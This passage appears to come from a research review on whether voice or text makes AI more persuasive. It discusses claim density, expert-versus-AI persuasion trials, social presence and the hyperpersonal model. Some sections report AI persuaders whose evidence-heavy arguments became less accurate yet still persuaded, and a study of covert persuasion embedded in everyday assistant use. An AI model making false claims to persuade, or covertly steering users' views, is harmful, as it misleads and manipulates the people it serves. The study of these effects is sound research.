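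Several later experiments used a hidden profile, a problem in which every member of a group receives some facts that the others don't have. The group can find the best answer only by pooling these facts. The task suits the theory because members have to convey their facts and then converge on a decision.

Münzer and Holmer gave such a problem to groups that communicated only in text, and varied parallelism, reprocessability and the immediacy of feedback. This is a better test than comparing email with a meeting, because differences in voice or facial expression could not explain the results. *Bridging the Gap Between Media Synchronicity and Task Performance* reports that, contrary to what Münzer and Holmer expected, the asynchronous features did not help people bring out the facts that only they knew.

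That result counts against the theory's claim about conveyance and weakens the case for expecting text to persuade better than speech when an argument relies on evidence. It may matter less for AI than for groups of people, though, because Münzer and Holmer measured whether people contributed what they knew. An AI persuader can easily produce its evidence, but the user may not take it in.

In *Differences are Different*, Robert, Dennis and Ahuja randomly assigned 46 student teams to talk face to face or use live text chat. The teams had already worked together for six to eight weeks. Each team decided which of ten applicants a university should admit, with facts about the applicants spread across its members. Two raters scored how much knowledge each team shared, to measure conveyance, and how well it combined that knowledge into a common understanding, to measure convergence.

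Sharing information and combining it went up and down together, depending on who was in the team. In its simplest form, the theory predicts that text would improve sharing but make it harder to combine what people knew. Among teams using text, the more racially diverse ones did better at both, and the more gender-diverse ones did worse at both. Among face-to-face teams, the more gender-diverse ones did better at both, while racial diversity made no clear difference.

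These patterns call for some caution because there were only 23 teams per medium, and teams were randomly assigned a medium but not a level of diversity. The measure of convergence also included private thinking about new information, which the 2008 theory counts as part of conveyance. That could be one reason the two measures moved together. Even so, the experiment gives little support to a general rule that text is better for conveyance and speech is better for convergence.

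The evidence for combining media is more favourable but thin. Hassell and Limayem had 55 people in 13 teams use a less synchronous medium, a more synchronous one or a mixture. The mixture worked best, but each condition had only about four teams, too few to test the difference for statistical significance. In *Virtual teams in and out of synchronicity*, DeLuca and Valacich (2006) studied eight mainly virtual teams in the field. Their results supported the theory, though with the usual limits of field data.

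George and colleagues' result was more striking, but like Daft and Lengel's finding about managers, it concerned choice of medium and not performance. They asked managers to imagine that a superior wanted them to deceive someone at work, and to say which medium they would use and why. About a fifth refused. Coders classified the reasons given by 293 of the others as either conveyance or convergence. Of the 193 who described convergence, 191 chose to meet or telephone, and of the 100 who described conveyance, 93 chose a memo or email. Overall, 97% of these choices fitted the theory.

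However, the managers were explaining choices they had just made. Someone who has picked the telephone is likely to mention getting a quick reaction, which coders would classify as convergence. George and colleagues also report that strategy explained only 5.2% of the variance in media choice. The apparent conflict with the 97% probably arises because the 5.2% comes from a statistical method that treated memos, telephone calls and other media as points on a numerical scale.

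### Mixed tasks and extra effort

A theory that says most tasks involve both conveyance and convergence can be difficult to prove wrong, because a researcher can attribute better results for text to conveyance and better results for speech to convergence. For a fair test, researchers have to specify which process dominates each task before anyone sees the results. In a study of AI, that means writing one conversation for conveying evidence and another for reaching agreement in advance, then checking that participants experience them differently.

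People may also compensate for a medium's limits, as Kinney and Watson suggested. In *Computer‐mediated communication*, Münzer and Borg (2008) raise the same possibility for groups. A team in a chat room might ask "so are we all agreed on the third applicant?" more often than a team around a table.

An AI could also compensate, and developers can tell it how. In speech, it could repeat the £222 that the resident would save by taking the bus and check that she followed the calculation. In text, it could ask one short question at a time. An experiment that gives the AI the same script in both modalities prevents this, so it might find a larger difference between text and voice than people would encounter in products that adapt to each.

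## Information rate: how much an AI can say in the time

A voice AI takes several seconds to say the £222 twice, and it can't say anything else in that time. A typed chatbot can show 300 words almost at once and let the resident skim them, but the same reply takes two minutes to speak at 150 words a minute. If an AI persuades people mainly by giving them a lot of information, speech could make it less persuasive, even if it sounds warm.

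None of the three theories directly addresses how much information an AI can deliver in a given time. Media synchronicity theory comes closest with its concept of conveyance, but that concerns how well people can digest information through a medium. The relevant evidence comes from recent experiments on typed AI.

### Counting an AI's claims

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK chat in text with one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. They randomly instructed the AI to use a technique from psychology, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values, to present plenty of facts and evidence, or simply to be as persuasive as it could. The instruction to present facts and evidence moved attitudes by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with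 8.3 for the instruction simply to be persuasive. The instruction to appeal to moral values moved attitudes less than either.

They also counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, or claim density. "Traffic fell by 12% after the charge" would count as a claim, but "the charge is fair" would not. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions, and 75% among models that had only their developers' conversational training.

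The researchers randomised the instructions, though, not the number of claims. An AI told to use evidence may also pick more relevant arguments or organise them better, so one more claim wouldn't necessarily add 0.3 points.

Removing the facts is a more direct test. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it in text with an AI that argued against it. Belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100 in the standard version, but by only 3.8 when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning and instead told stories and appealed to empathy. This change removed several things at once, including sources and precise figures. The AI made as much effort to build rapport as before, so rapport evidently could not replace the evidence.

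### AI against expert persuaders

If claims matter this much, an AI should be more persuasive than people who produce them more slowly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (2026), using the 18,978 typed conversations mentioned at the start. In three of their four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal out of 100, chatted with a partner for a median of 14 minutes and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI. The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, used the facts-and-evidence strategy from the *Levers* study. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

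| Persuader | Number of people | Preparation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Seven days' notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 87 | Four days' notice and about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
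| AI | – | – | About 13 |

Four of the debaters were world champions, the group chose the topics, and the best debater could win £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After using it, they made more claims per conversation, up from roughly 3 to 4.6, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, too little to distinguish from chance. The AI was more persuasive on all ten topics, and no individual persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

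### The throughput test

Before coaching, the debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds. The AI wrote 294 words and started in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether this speed and volume explained the AI's lead by making a constrained version that wrote about as much as a debater and about as slowly.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore set a new target each day to bring the overall average towards their goal:

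target = (goal − share of conversations done × average so far) ÷ (1 − share done).

Suppose the goal is 51 words and a model has averaged 57 halfway through. Its next target is (51 − 0.5 × 57) ÷ 0.5 = 45 words. This method matched the AI's average length to the debaters' without matching each reply. The constrained AI averaged 55 words, with a 92-second delay.

With 81% fewer words per reply, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, a 68% reduction. Its persuasive effect fell by only about 30%, or 4.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5), which made it about as persuasive as the coached debaters. The first dozen claims seem to have added much more to the effect than the next 25.

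Participants' ratings of their partner fit the idea that information was the main loss. Ratings of argument strength and of how much people had learned each fell by about 11.8 points, while feeling understood fell by 6.8 and enjoyment by 6.4. The constrained AI seemed more human, by 7.5 points, yet persuaded less. This counts against the view that voice works mainly by making an AI sound like a person. Seeming human may still have helped a little, but not enough to make up for the other losses.

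Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, explained 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. The number of claims would probably predict one person's response less well, because averages usually fit a line much more closely than individual conversations do. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders.

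Information rate is a weaker explanation for the coached debaters, who tied with the constrained AI while making fewer than half as many claims. Something else must have helped them, perhaps a better choice of argument or a better sense of what the other person cared about.

The researchers give three possible reasons why more claims might persuade better, and each has different consequences for voice:

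- Each claim may add a little. A voice AI would then lose some influence with every claim it had no time to make.
- More claims may improve the chance of reaching the one argument that matters to this person. A voice AI could make up for lost time by asking what she cares about first.
- People may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. A voice AI would then only have to leave the impression of having many, and a listener can't scroll back to count them.

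The claims didn't have to be true to persuade. In the *Levers* study, the facts-and-evidence instruction reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for one version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people reading the claims were very poor at noticing false ones. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with participants' sense that the partner had made things up (0.05). Speech may therefore not make false claims much harder to catch, even though listeners can't reread them.

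### Separating length from delay

The throughput test changed length and delay together, so we can't tell which one caused the AI's 4.2-point drop. Someone who waits a minute and a half for 55 words may lose interest. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports that slower replies made people feel less engaged and think the virtual character was less competent.

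The way an answer arrives can also change how people judge it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Each doubling of the wait made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question. The same stored answers won 57% of decisive votes when the text appeared gradually, but only 29% when it appeared all at once. Timing therefore affected people's opinion of identical words, though voting for an answer isn't the same as changing your mind. Speech always arrives gradually, so it may share some of this advantage.

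A voice AI normally gives short replies quickly, which the throughput test did not cover. Costello and colleagues came closer when they told one version of their AI to keep its replies as short as possible and added no delay. This version used 588 words and made 18 claims per conversation, compared with 1,226 words and 26 claims for the standard version. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 13.8 points with the short version and 10.9 with the standard one, so there was no sign that brevity made the AI less persuasive. The short version mostly dropped the rapport-building and kept the evidence.

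However, that experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points. If the number of claims matters as much as the throughput test suggests, going from 26 claims to 18 would reduce persuasion by about 1.5 points, which the experiment probably would not have detected.

A better test would have four groups, with long or short replies that arrive either immediately or after a delay. To study voice, researchers could also compare people who see text appear at 150 words a minute with people who read at their own pace. This would measure how much the slower rate reduces persuasion when no voice is involved.

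### How much can a voice AI say in 14 minutes?

The typical conversation in the expert-persuader experiments had six or seven turns. Taking 6.5 replies of 294 words gives

6.5 × 294 ≈ 1,910 words.

If people read 240 words a minute and a voice AI speaks 150, the replies would take about 8 minutes to read and 13 minutes to hear. Both rates are round assumptions, not taken from the experiments. In a 14-minute conversation, listening to all the replies would leave the user one minute to talk.

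If the AI speaks for 7 of the 14 minutes, it says 1,050 words, or 55% of the typed total. At the same number of claims per word, it would make about 20 claims instead of 37.

The two AI conditions give a rough idea of what that would cost. Assume that each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount of persuasion. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, so a doubling is worth about 2.6 points. Going from 37 claims down to 20 would then reduce the effect by

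4.2 × ln(37/20) ÷ ln(37/12) ≈ 2.3 points.

A logarithmic scale is more realistic here than a fixed value per claim. At 0.3 points each, the 25 claims lost in the throughput test would have meant a drop of 7.5 points, well above the 4.2 that the researchers found.

The estimate depends on several other assumptions:

- Each turn contains one AI reply of average length, with claims spread evenly through it.
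- The spoken conversation lasts as long as the typed one, and the AI talks for half of it.
- The loss of claims caused the whole 4.2-point drop. If the 92-second delay caused part of it, a voice AI that answers quickly would lose less.
- People find a claim equally persuasive whether they hear it or read it, and the voice adds nothing of its own.

A loss of 2.3 points is about a sixth of the typed AI's effect in these studies. It would also cancel the 2-point advantage for voice in the earlier example about the driving charge. An experiment that gave both groups 14 minutes could therefore find no difference even if the voice itself had helped.

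Small changes in how the AI speaks make a large difference to the estimate:

| Spoken version | Words | Claims | Estimated loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes at 150 words a minute | 1,050 | 20 | 2.3 |
| 7 minutes at 200 words a minute | 1,400 | 27 | 1.2 |
| 10 minutes at 150 words a minute | 1,500 | 29 | 0.9 |
| 7 minutes at 150 words a minute, with the constrained AI's claims per word | 1,050 | 35 | 0.2 |

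With 6.5 replies per conversation, the ordinary AI made a claim about every 52 words, while the constrained AI made one about every 30. A voice AI as concise as the constrained one would lose almost nothing if listeners could keep up with five claims a minute. They might not be able to, because readers can slow down for the difficult parts of a dense reply, while listeners have to interrupt.

The number of claims also depends on the model. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 2.01 claims per message, nearly three times the 0.70 in the *Levers* study, which used the same persuasion instructions. The newer model is the most obvious explanation, although nobody compared the two models directly. If a company uses a smaller model for voice than for text, its voice AI could make fewer claims simply because the model is smaller.

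If the AI says only 40 words at a time, it needs about 26 replies to say 1,050 words, and the user has to respond between them. The extra turns give the AI more chances to learn what she cares about, but each change of speaker takes time and gives her another chance to change the subject.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to speech, because spoken and face-to-face conversations differ from text in many ways besides speed, and people might be more or less persuasive in them. They also give reasons not to expect a large change. They cite the small advantage of political video over text and an experiment in which adding skilled, non-judgmental listening to video conversations did not increase persuasion.

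### What is left after several months

The AI's advantage over human persuaders shrank with time. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the three attitude experiments again, and 2,782 people re-rated the proposals, a median of ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

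After ten months, 14% of the AI's original effect remained. If a 2.3-point difference between text and voice faded at the same rate, about 0.3 points would be left. The difference might fade faster or slower, because people may remember what they hear differently from what they read.

The elaboration likelihood model is one reason to expect fast, dense persuasion to fade sooner, since people have less time to think it through. The researchers expected this too, but the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the slower human persuaders did. This weakens one argument that spoken persuasion is especially short-lived. In the *Levers* study, only 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month, so most of the fading probably happens within the first few weeks.

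We don't know whether talking to a voice AI every day would sustain the effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) gives some reason to doubt it. One open conversation about universal basic income moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, but eight weeks of subtle persuasion during ordinary use of an assistant had little effect. The assistant slipped in arguments only occasionally, which is very different from spending 14 minutes making a case.

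### Changing minds and getting people to act

Information may matter less when the aim is to get people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions, again in typed conversations. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate page. In the first of two experiments, models instructed to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for models given other instructions. But they raised the share of people who signed by about 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the others.

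The second experiment compared eight strategies. The table shows how much some of them raised signing relative to a control group.

| Strategy | Increase in signing (pp) |
|---|---|
| Giving information about the issue | 16.2 |
| Leading the person through increasingly specific commitments | 20.6 |
| Planning when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Letting the AI combine all the strategies | 23.7 |

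Information about the issue was the least effective of the eight, but it still persuaded many people to sign. It was particularly good at changing opinions but had no such advantage in getting people to act.

Likewise, in conditions where people said they had learned more, their attitudes changed more (a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment), but they were no more likely to sign (−0.15). The researchers also found no correlation between how much a condition changed attitudes and how many signatures it produced. One experiment had only 15 conditions and the other had 8, so this result can't rule out a moderate correlation. The comparison of strategies is stronger evidence, because about 1,000 people received each one.

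A likely explanation is that the conversations changed attitudes and signing in different people. Attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among existing supporters, who didn't need more information to be convinced.

Facts may still help change behaviour. In the fourth expert-persuader experiment, an AI and professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21p on average and the canvassers by 7p. The AI's instructions were to explain what a donation would achieve, which is different from giving information about the issue. But the experiment tested only one AI strategy, so the facts may not have been the reason for the AI's success. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

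For voice, this means the 2.3-point estimate applies to opinions and can't be carried over to signatures, donations or the products people choose after a spoken conversation. Speech's slower flow of information might do little harm when the AI is trying to change what people do. If the resident already supports the driving charge, the AI needs less than five seconds, at 150 words a minute, to ask, "When will you write to the council, and what will you say?"

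## Social presence: the sense of talking to someone

The intuition behind social presence theory is that a question may be harder to brush aside when it seems to come from somebody. People usually argue that voice AI is persuasive because hearing a voice strengthens the sense of being with someone, and people who feel this more strongly are easier to persuade.

### From a quality of the medium to a feeling

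Short, Williams and Christie (1976) defined social presence as "the degree of salience of the other person in the interaction" and the resulting importance of the relationship. They considered it a "quality of the medium itself" (Oh, Bailenson and Welch, 2018, *A Systematic Review of Social Presence*). On this view, a telephone call has more presence than a letter no matter who is calling, because it carries a voice, and a meeting has more still. They also pointed out that even a perfect link would never let anyone offer the person at the other end a biscuit, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Social Presence Theory* (alexcornell, 2019).

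Joseph Walther, a communication researcher, objected that people adapt to whatever medium they have. In *Theories of Computer-Mediated Communication and Interpersonal Relations* (2012), he describes an experiment in which pairs discussed a controversial issue face to face or by live text chat. The researchers privately asked one person in each pair to be more or less friendly. Face to face, that person's voice and movements conveyed how friendly they were, and their words had no significant influence. In text chat, their words conveyed it about as well as voice and movement had in person.

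Many later researchers treated social presence as a feeling, which can differ between two people using the same app, but they never settled on one definition. In *Re-examining Social Presence*, Terry and Doolittle found definitions ranging from the features of a medium to a state that people experience.

If social presence is a property of the medium, every voice AI has more of it than every typed chatbot, but this doesn't follow if presence is a feeling. A chatbot that remembers what the resident said about night-shift nurses could easily seem more present than a voice reading out a bus timetable.

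### Computers as social actors

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues argued that people automatically apply social rules to computers. People are polite to computers, for example, and apply gender stereotypes to them. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) explains how researchers connect this to persuasion. When a chatbot is responsive and seems to empathise, people treat it as a conversation partner, and they may then rely more on mental shortcuts and resist less.

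People can feel they are talking to someone without hearing a voice. They responded to ELIZA, a simple typed chatbot from the 1960s, as if they were talking to a person, as Cheng, Bloch and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents*. In the review by Oh and colleagues, greater interactivity raised social presence in 13 of 15 findings, though in two of these the effect depended on the user's personality. Typed AI is already highly interactive, so giving it a voice may add less social presence than replacing a letter with a telephone call.

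### Measuring a feeling

Researchers usually measure social presence with a questionnaire after the conversation. Schimpf, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, used four statements, such as "Regarding the goal assistant, I had a sense of human contact", which people rated from 1 to 7. Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Is voice really persuasive?*, used nine, including "I felt as if it was an intelligent being". They combined these nine with four ratings of the assistant's human qualities, such as one from "machine-like" to "human-like", into a single human-likeness score.

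These items don't all measure the same thing. Someone may find a chatbot intelligent without feeling any human contact. Some of the items also sound like compliments, so a person who enjoyed the conversation may rate the chatbot highly on all of them.

A more human appearance doesn't reliably raise presence scores either. Walther cites an experiment in which abstract avatars scored higher than lifelike ones on all three of its overlapping measures of presence.

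### Does a voice increase social presence?

Oh and colleagues collected 233 findings from 152 studies on what increases social presence. Six comparisons included both text and audio. Audio produced more presence than text in four and made no difference in one. In the sixth it produced less, depending on how involved people were with the product. The review came out in 2018, before today's chatbots existed.

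*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) reports a larger and more relevant experiment, with 2,165 American adults. Each clicked a button to ask 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. The "language model" was a simulation that gave everyone the same answers, except that it called itself either "I" or "the system". Some people only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud.

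The voice made the system seem more human-like and its answers seem more accurate. It had no detectable effect on how trustworthy people found the system overall, how risky they thought a wrong answer would be, or whether they would check the answer elsewhere. The gain in perceived accuracy was larger for health and smaller for medication and careers.

Everyone clicked the same button, so the experiment isolates the effect of hearing the AI, unlike the comparisons of typed and spoken conversation described earlier. But seeming human-like is not quite the same as social presence, and nobody had a real conversation. People who heard the voice could also read the answer, so the result may not apply to voice alone.

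### Does social presence persuade?

Studies often find that people who report more social presence also respond more favourably. Oh and colleagues cite one in which shoppers who felt more presence on a retail website also trusted it more and were more willing to buy. This doesn't show that presence caused the trust, because shoppers may feel more presence on a website they already trust.

Schimpf and colleagues tested whether social presence makes people more committed to a goal. In December 2024 they had 543 people in the UK choose a personal goal, such as running a marathon, and use one of five text chatbots to plan how to reach it. The simplest worked like a form, with two fixed messages. The most elaborate used GPT-4o to guide people step by step, suggest examples and give feedback on what they wrote.

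The elaborate chatbot raised social presence by an estimated 0.52 points on the seven-point scale. Each extra point of presence went with 0.11 points more commitment on a five-point scale. Multiplying the two gives the estimated gain through presence:

0.52 × 0.11 ≈ 0.06 points.

In the researchers' analysis, this indirect effect was statistically significant, but the elaborate chatbot did not make people more committed overall. Its estimated total effect was −0.10 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The gap between the group averages was larger and also favored the form-like chatbot (4.22, against 3.96 for the elaborate one). People who used the elaborate chatbot also reported a weaker intention to act on their plan (5.22 out of 7, compared with 5.87).

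The two chatbots differed in much more than presence. The elaborate one led people to write far more specific goals, which the researchers suggest may have made people realise how much work was involved. The study also had no voice condition, and it measured commitment to goals people chose themselves rather than agreement with a position an AI argued for. Presence might affect commitment but not opinions, or the reverse.

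Making a conversation more pleasant may not make it more persuasive either. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) found that a voice AI nearly always avoided challenging people directly. This affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with how much their opinions changed.

### A test with branded pasta ingredients

Ischen and colleagues tested the whole chain in one preregistered experiment. In June and July 2020, 450 people in the Netherlands asked a virtual assistant for a dinner recipe and picked one of three pasta dishes. The assistant then listed eleven ingredients, five of them from named brands. One group typed and read, another spoke and listened, and a third spoke and listened but could also see the conversation as text on the screen.

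The researchers expected voice to seem more human-like. They also thought it might lower people's persuasion knowledge, which is how well they recognize that someone is trying to persuade them and how ready they are to cope with it. Someone who feels they are talking to a helpful companion may not think about advertising. Talking might also take more mental effort, and earlier research had found that mentally busy people are less likely to notice a sales pitch.

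They measured persuasion knowledge by asking how much people agreed with four statements, such as "The aim of this virtual assistant is to sell products". They measured mental effort with a single question.

| Average score | Text (203 people) | Voice with transcript (134) | Voice only (113) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness (1–7) | 4.20 | 3.84 | 3.59 |
| Mental effort (1–7) | 3.11 | 3.41 | 3.49 |
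| Persuasion knowledge (1–7) | 4.55 | 4.54 | 4.29 |
| Brands recognised afterwards (0–5) | 2.36 | 2.66 | 1.61 |
| Attitude to the brands (1–7) | 5.00 | 5.05 | 4.84 |
| Intention to buy them (1–7) | 4.19 | 4.30 | 4.21 |

The text assistant seemed significantly more human-like than either voice assistant, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that the synthetic voice kept reminding people they were dealing with a machine, while readers could imagine something more human. Iglesias and Packard (2023), in *Text vs. Voice*, offer another possible reason. In their experiments, people preferred to disclose information to an AI by text, which they saw as the authentic way for a machine to communicate.

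Mental effort also worked in an unexpected direction. People who put in more effort were more likely to recognise the sales pitch, perhaps because they were paying closer attention. Voice could therefore raise persuasion knowledge by being harder work, but the effect was tiny. In the researchers' model, voice alone took 0.40 points more effort than text, and each point of effort went with 0.12 points more persuasion knowledge:

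0.40 × 0.12 ≈ 0.05 points.

Each point of persuasion knowledge was in turn associated with 0.22 points less intention to buy, so this route lowered buying intentions by only about 0.01 points. Persuasion knowledge was lowest in the voice-only group, although the difference from the text group was not significant. The researchers conclude that people recognise a sales pitch more easily in speech, but the group averages don't support that.

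The transcript helped people remember the brands, as media synchronicity theory would predict, because they could look back at the list. It did not noticeably reduce effort, which Ischen and colleagues take as a sign that the extra effort came from having to speak.

Attitudes and buying intentions were nearly the same in all three groups. Intention to buy was 0.02 points higher with voice alone than with text, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points, or 5% of the scale's range. A large advantage for voice is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed the 2-point advantage in the example about the driving charge. Nobody received a recipe without brands, so we don't know whether any version of the assistant persuaded people at all.

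Uneven dropout is a more serious problem. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, but the text group ended up with almost twice as many people as the voice-only group. They excluded 398 people for barely using the assistant or failing to recall its recommendation, and 37 more who couldn't hear it. The people left in the voice-only group were also less familiar with virtual assistants. The analysis adjusted for familiarity but could not adjust for every other way the groups might have differed.

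Text also did better in an earlier experiment. In *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, Voorveld and Araujo gave 180 people scenarios in which an assistant recommended something. The smart-speaker version raised the most concern about security, and recommendations on a screen were the most persuasive. But people may react differently to a scenario than to a real conversation.

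### Does a 2020 assistant still represent voice AI?

The pasta assistant followed a script and spoke in "Xander", a synthetic male voice built into the Chrome browser. People had to click a microphone before they could talk. The assistant never argued for anything or responded to a doubt.

Frantzi and colleagues tested a system closer to current products. Their British participants talked with GPT-4o for about ten minutes on average and could interrupt it. The researchers instructed it to argue that feminism had gone too far, to argue that it had not gone far enough, or to take no side, depending on the group. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI. Opinions shifted towards whichever side the AI took, with a larger shift when it was pro-feminist, and they also moved in a pro-feminist direction when the AI had no assigned side. The experiment had no text group, so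 it can't show what the voice contributed, but it shows that a spoken AI can move opinion on a contested question.

The low score for human-likeness is probably the 2020 finding that has aged worst, since it may have depended on a voice that would now seem outdated. The more recent voice in *Believing Anthropomorphism* made the system seem more human-like. But Eugene Cho and colleagues found in 2019 that a voice assistant seemed more human-like than a typed one, so the technology of the time can't be the whole explanation. The task may matter too, because in their study seeming more human-like improved attitudes towards the assistant only for practical tasks.

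The extra effort may also have shrunk, if it came from clicking a microphone and speaking to a rigid script. The poorer memory for brands is more likely to persist, because a listener without a transcript can't look back at what was said, however natural the voice sounds.

### Why mediation analysis can't prove the chain

The goal-setting study and the pasta experiment both used mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a chatbot or a modality into indirect and direct effects. The indirect effect runs through an intermediate state such as presence, and the direct effect is everything else. Researchers calculate the indirect effect as a product, as in the goal-setting example.

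The estimated effect of presence on attitudes is the weak point. Researchers randomly assign who hears a voice but not who feels more presence, and people who feel more presence may differ in other ways from those who feel less.

Suppose that social presence has no effect on attitudes, and that half the participants are easy-going and half are sceptical. Suppose also that the easy-going participants feel more social presence when they talk to an AI and change their minds more readily.

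| | Presence with text | Presence with voice | Attitude change with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-going people | 5.0 | 5.8 | 14 points |
| Sceptical people | 3.0 | 3.8 | 6 points |

Voice raises presence by 0.8 points for everyone, but the average attitude change is 10 points in both modalities, so voice gains nothing. A researcher who doesn't know who is easy-going sees only that people with 2 more points of presence changed their attitudes by 8 points more. That looks like 4 points of attitude change for each point of presence, and the mediation analysis gives an indirect effect of

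0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points.

The total effect is zero, so the analysis also has to produce a direct effect of −3.2 points. The researcher might then draw two conclusions that are false in this example, that presence helps to persuade people and that something else about voice puts them off.

Both experiments produced this pattern. Schimpf and colleagues found a gain through presence, but a larger loss outweighed it. In the pasta experiment, text gained an estimated 0.32 points in buying intention over voice alone by seeming more human-like, but the other estimated effects cancelled nearly all of that gain. These opposing effects may be real, and specific goals could well discourage people, as Schimpf and colleagues suggest. But the same numbers could appear if presence and human-likeness had no influence.

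In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, people who found the system more human-like also found it much more trustworthy. Adding a voice made the system seem more human-like but did not detectably raise trust. An effect that small could have gone undetected even in a large sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that seeming human-like causes the higher trust.

Agreeing with the AI can also raise people's ratings of presence when they are asked after the conversation. Asking halfway through, before the AI makes its main case, would reduce this effect but would not remove differences between easy-going and sceptical people.

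A better test would change presence directly, and Cheng and colleagues have shown that this is possible with audio alone. Twenty-four people each had four three-minute conversations with an AI about subjects such as the best show they had watched recently. In some, the AI's voice seemed to come from a particular spot in the room. In others, people also heard it doing things, such as typing on a laptop.

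Both techniques increased the sense that the AI was in the room. But the background sounds also made it seem less attentive, made its messages harder to follow and gave a worse social impression. If the AI had tried and failed to persuade people, that would not have shown that presence is useless, because seeming less attentive could have cancelled the benefit.

An experimenter could avoid this problem by raising presence in several unrelated ways. One group might hear the voice from a fixed place in the room, another might talk to an AI that refers to something they said earlier, and a third might talk to an AI that introduces itself by name. If attitudes rose in proportion to presence in all three groups, a side effect of any one technique would be unlikely to explain the result.

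### The hyperpersonal model: fewer cues, better impressions

Walther proposed a rival account in 1996, which he called the hyperpersonal model. He argued that people who communicate in text can form warmer and more favourable impressions than they would in person. Walther describes four processes that could produce this:

- The receiver fills in whatever the medium leaves out, and tends to idealise the sender if the early signs are good.
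- The sender chooses what to reveal, without interruptions or awkward habits that would spoil the impression.
- The channel lets the sender edit a message, with no need to attend to anyone's face or posture.
- Feedback strengthens the effect, because each person responds to a flattering picture of the other, who may then start to live up to it.

A typed AI can write without stumbles and without taking time to edit. The resident who reads its case for the driving charge may imagine a well-informed and fair-minded planner behind the words. A voice leaves less to her imagination, and if it sounds bored or salesy, she no longer pictures that planner. Ischen and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why their text assistant seemed more human-like.

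Two experiments on conversations between people had conflicting results on how voice and text affect impressions of a partner. Nicholas Epley and Justin Kruger led interviewers to expect someone of high or low intelligence. The expectation faded among interviewers who heard their partner but persisted among those who read the answers as text. However, the text was a transcript of answers spoken to a different interviewer. When Walther and two colleagues repeated the study with partners who typed their own replies, interviewers rated text partners as more intelligent than voice partners.

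Likewise, an experimenter who shows an AI's spoken script as text may make the typed version look worse than if the AI had written it for readers.

Some evidence also supports the editing process. Students who thought they were writing to a prestigious professor revised their messages more than those who thought they had an undesirable partner, and raters found the more heavily edited messages more affectionate. But researchers have rarely tested whether the four processes work together, and Walther acknowledges that the role of feedback needs more study.

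The model is also about impressions, so like social presence theory, it needs an extra step before it can predict persuasion. In the pasta experiment, text seemed more human-like but sold no better. Some persuasion researchers have argued that text should persuade less because it hides personal cues, leaving people to judge only the arguments. Walther objects that such studies used very short conversations between strangers, which gave people too little time to form an impression through text. Many experiments on AI also rely on one short conversation, though an AI that writes 300 words at a time gives people more text on which to base an impression.

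An experiment could separate the two accounts by varying how the AI is introduced. Half the participants might read that it was built with leading transport researchers, and the other half that it is a general-purpose chatbot. If readers imagine what text leaves out about the AI, the flattering introduction should matter more in text, where nothing contradicts it. If that introduction added 3 points to the typed AI's persuasive effect but only 1 point to the spoken AI's, the hyperpersonal model would explain the difference, while social presence theory gives no reason to expect it.

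## Tone and identity: what the voice itself adds

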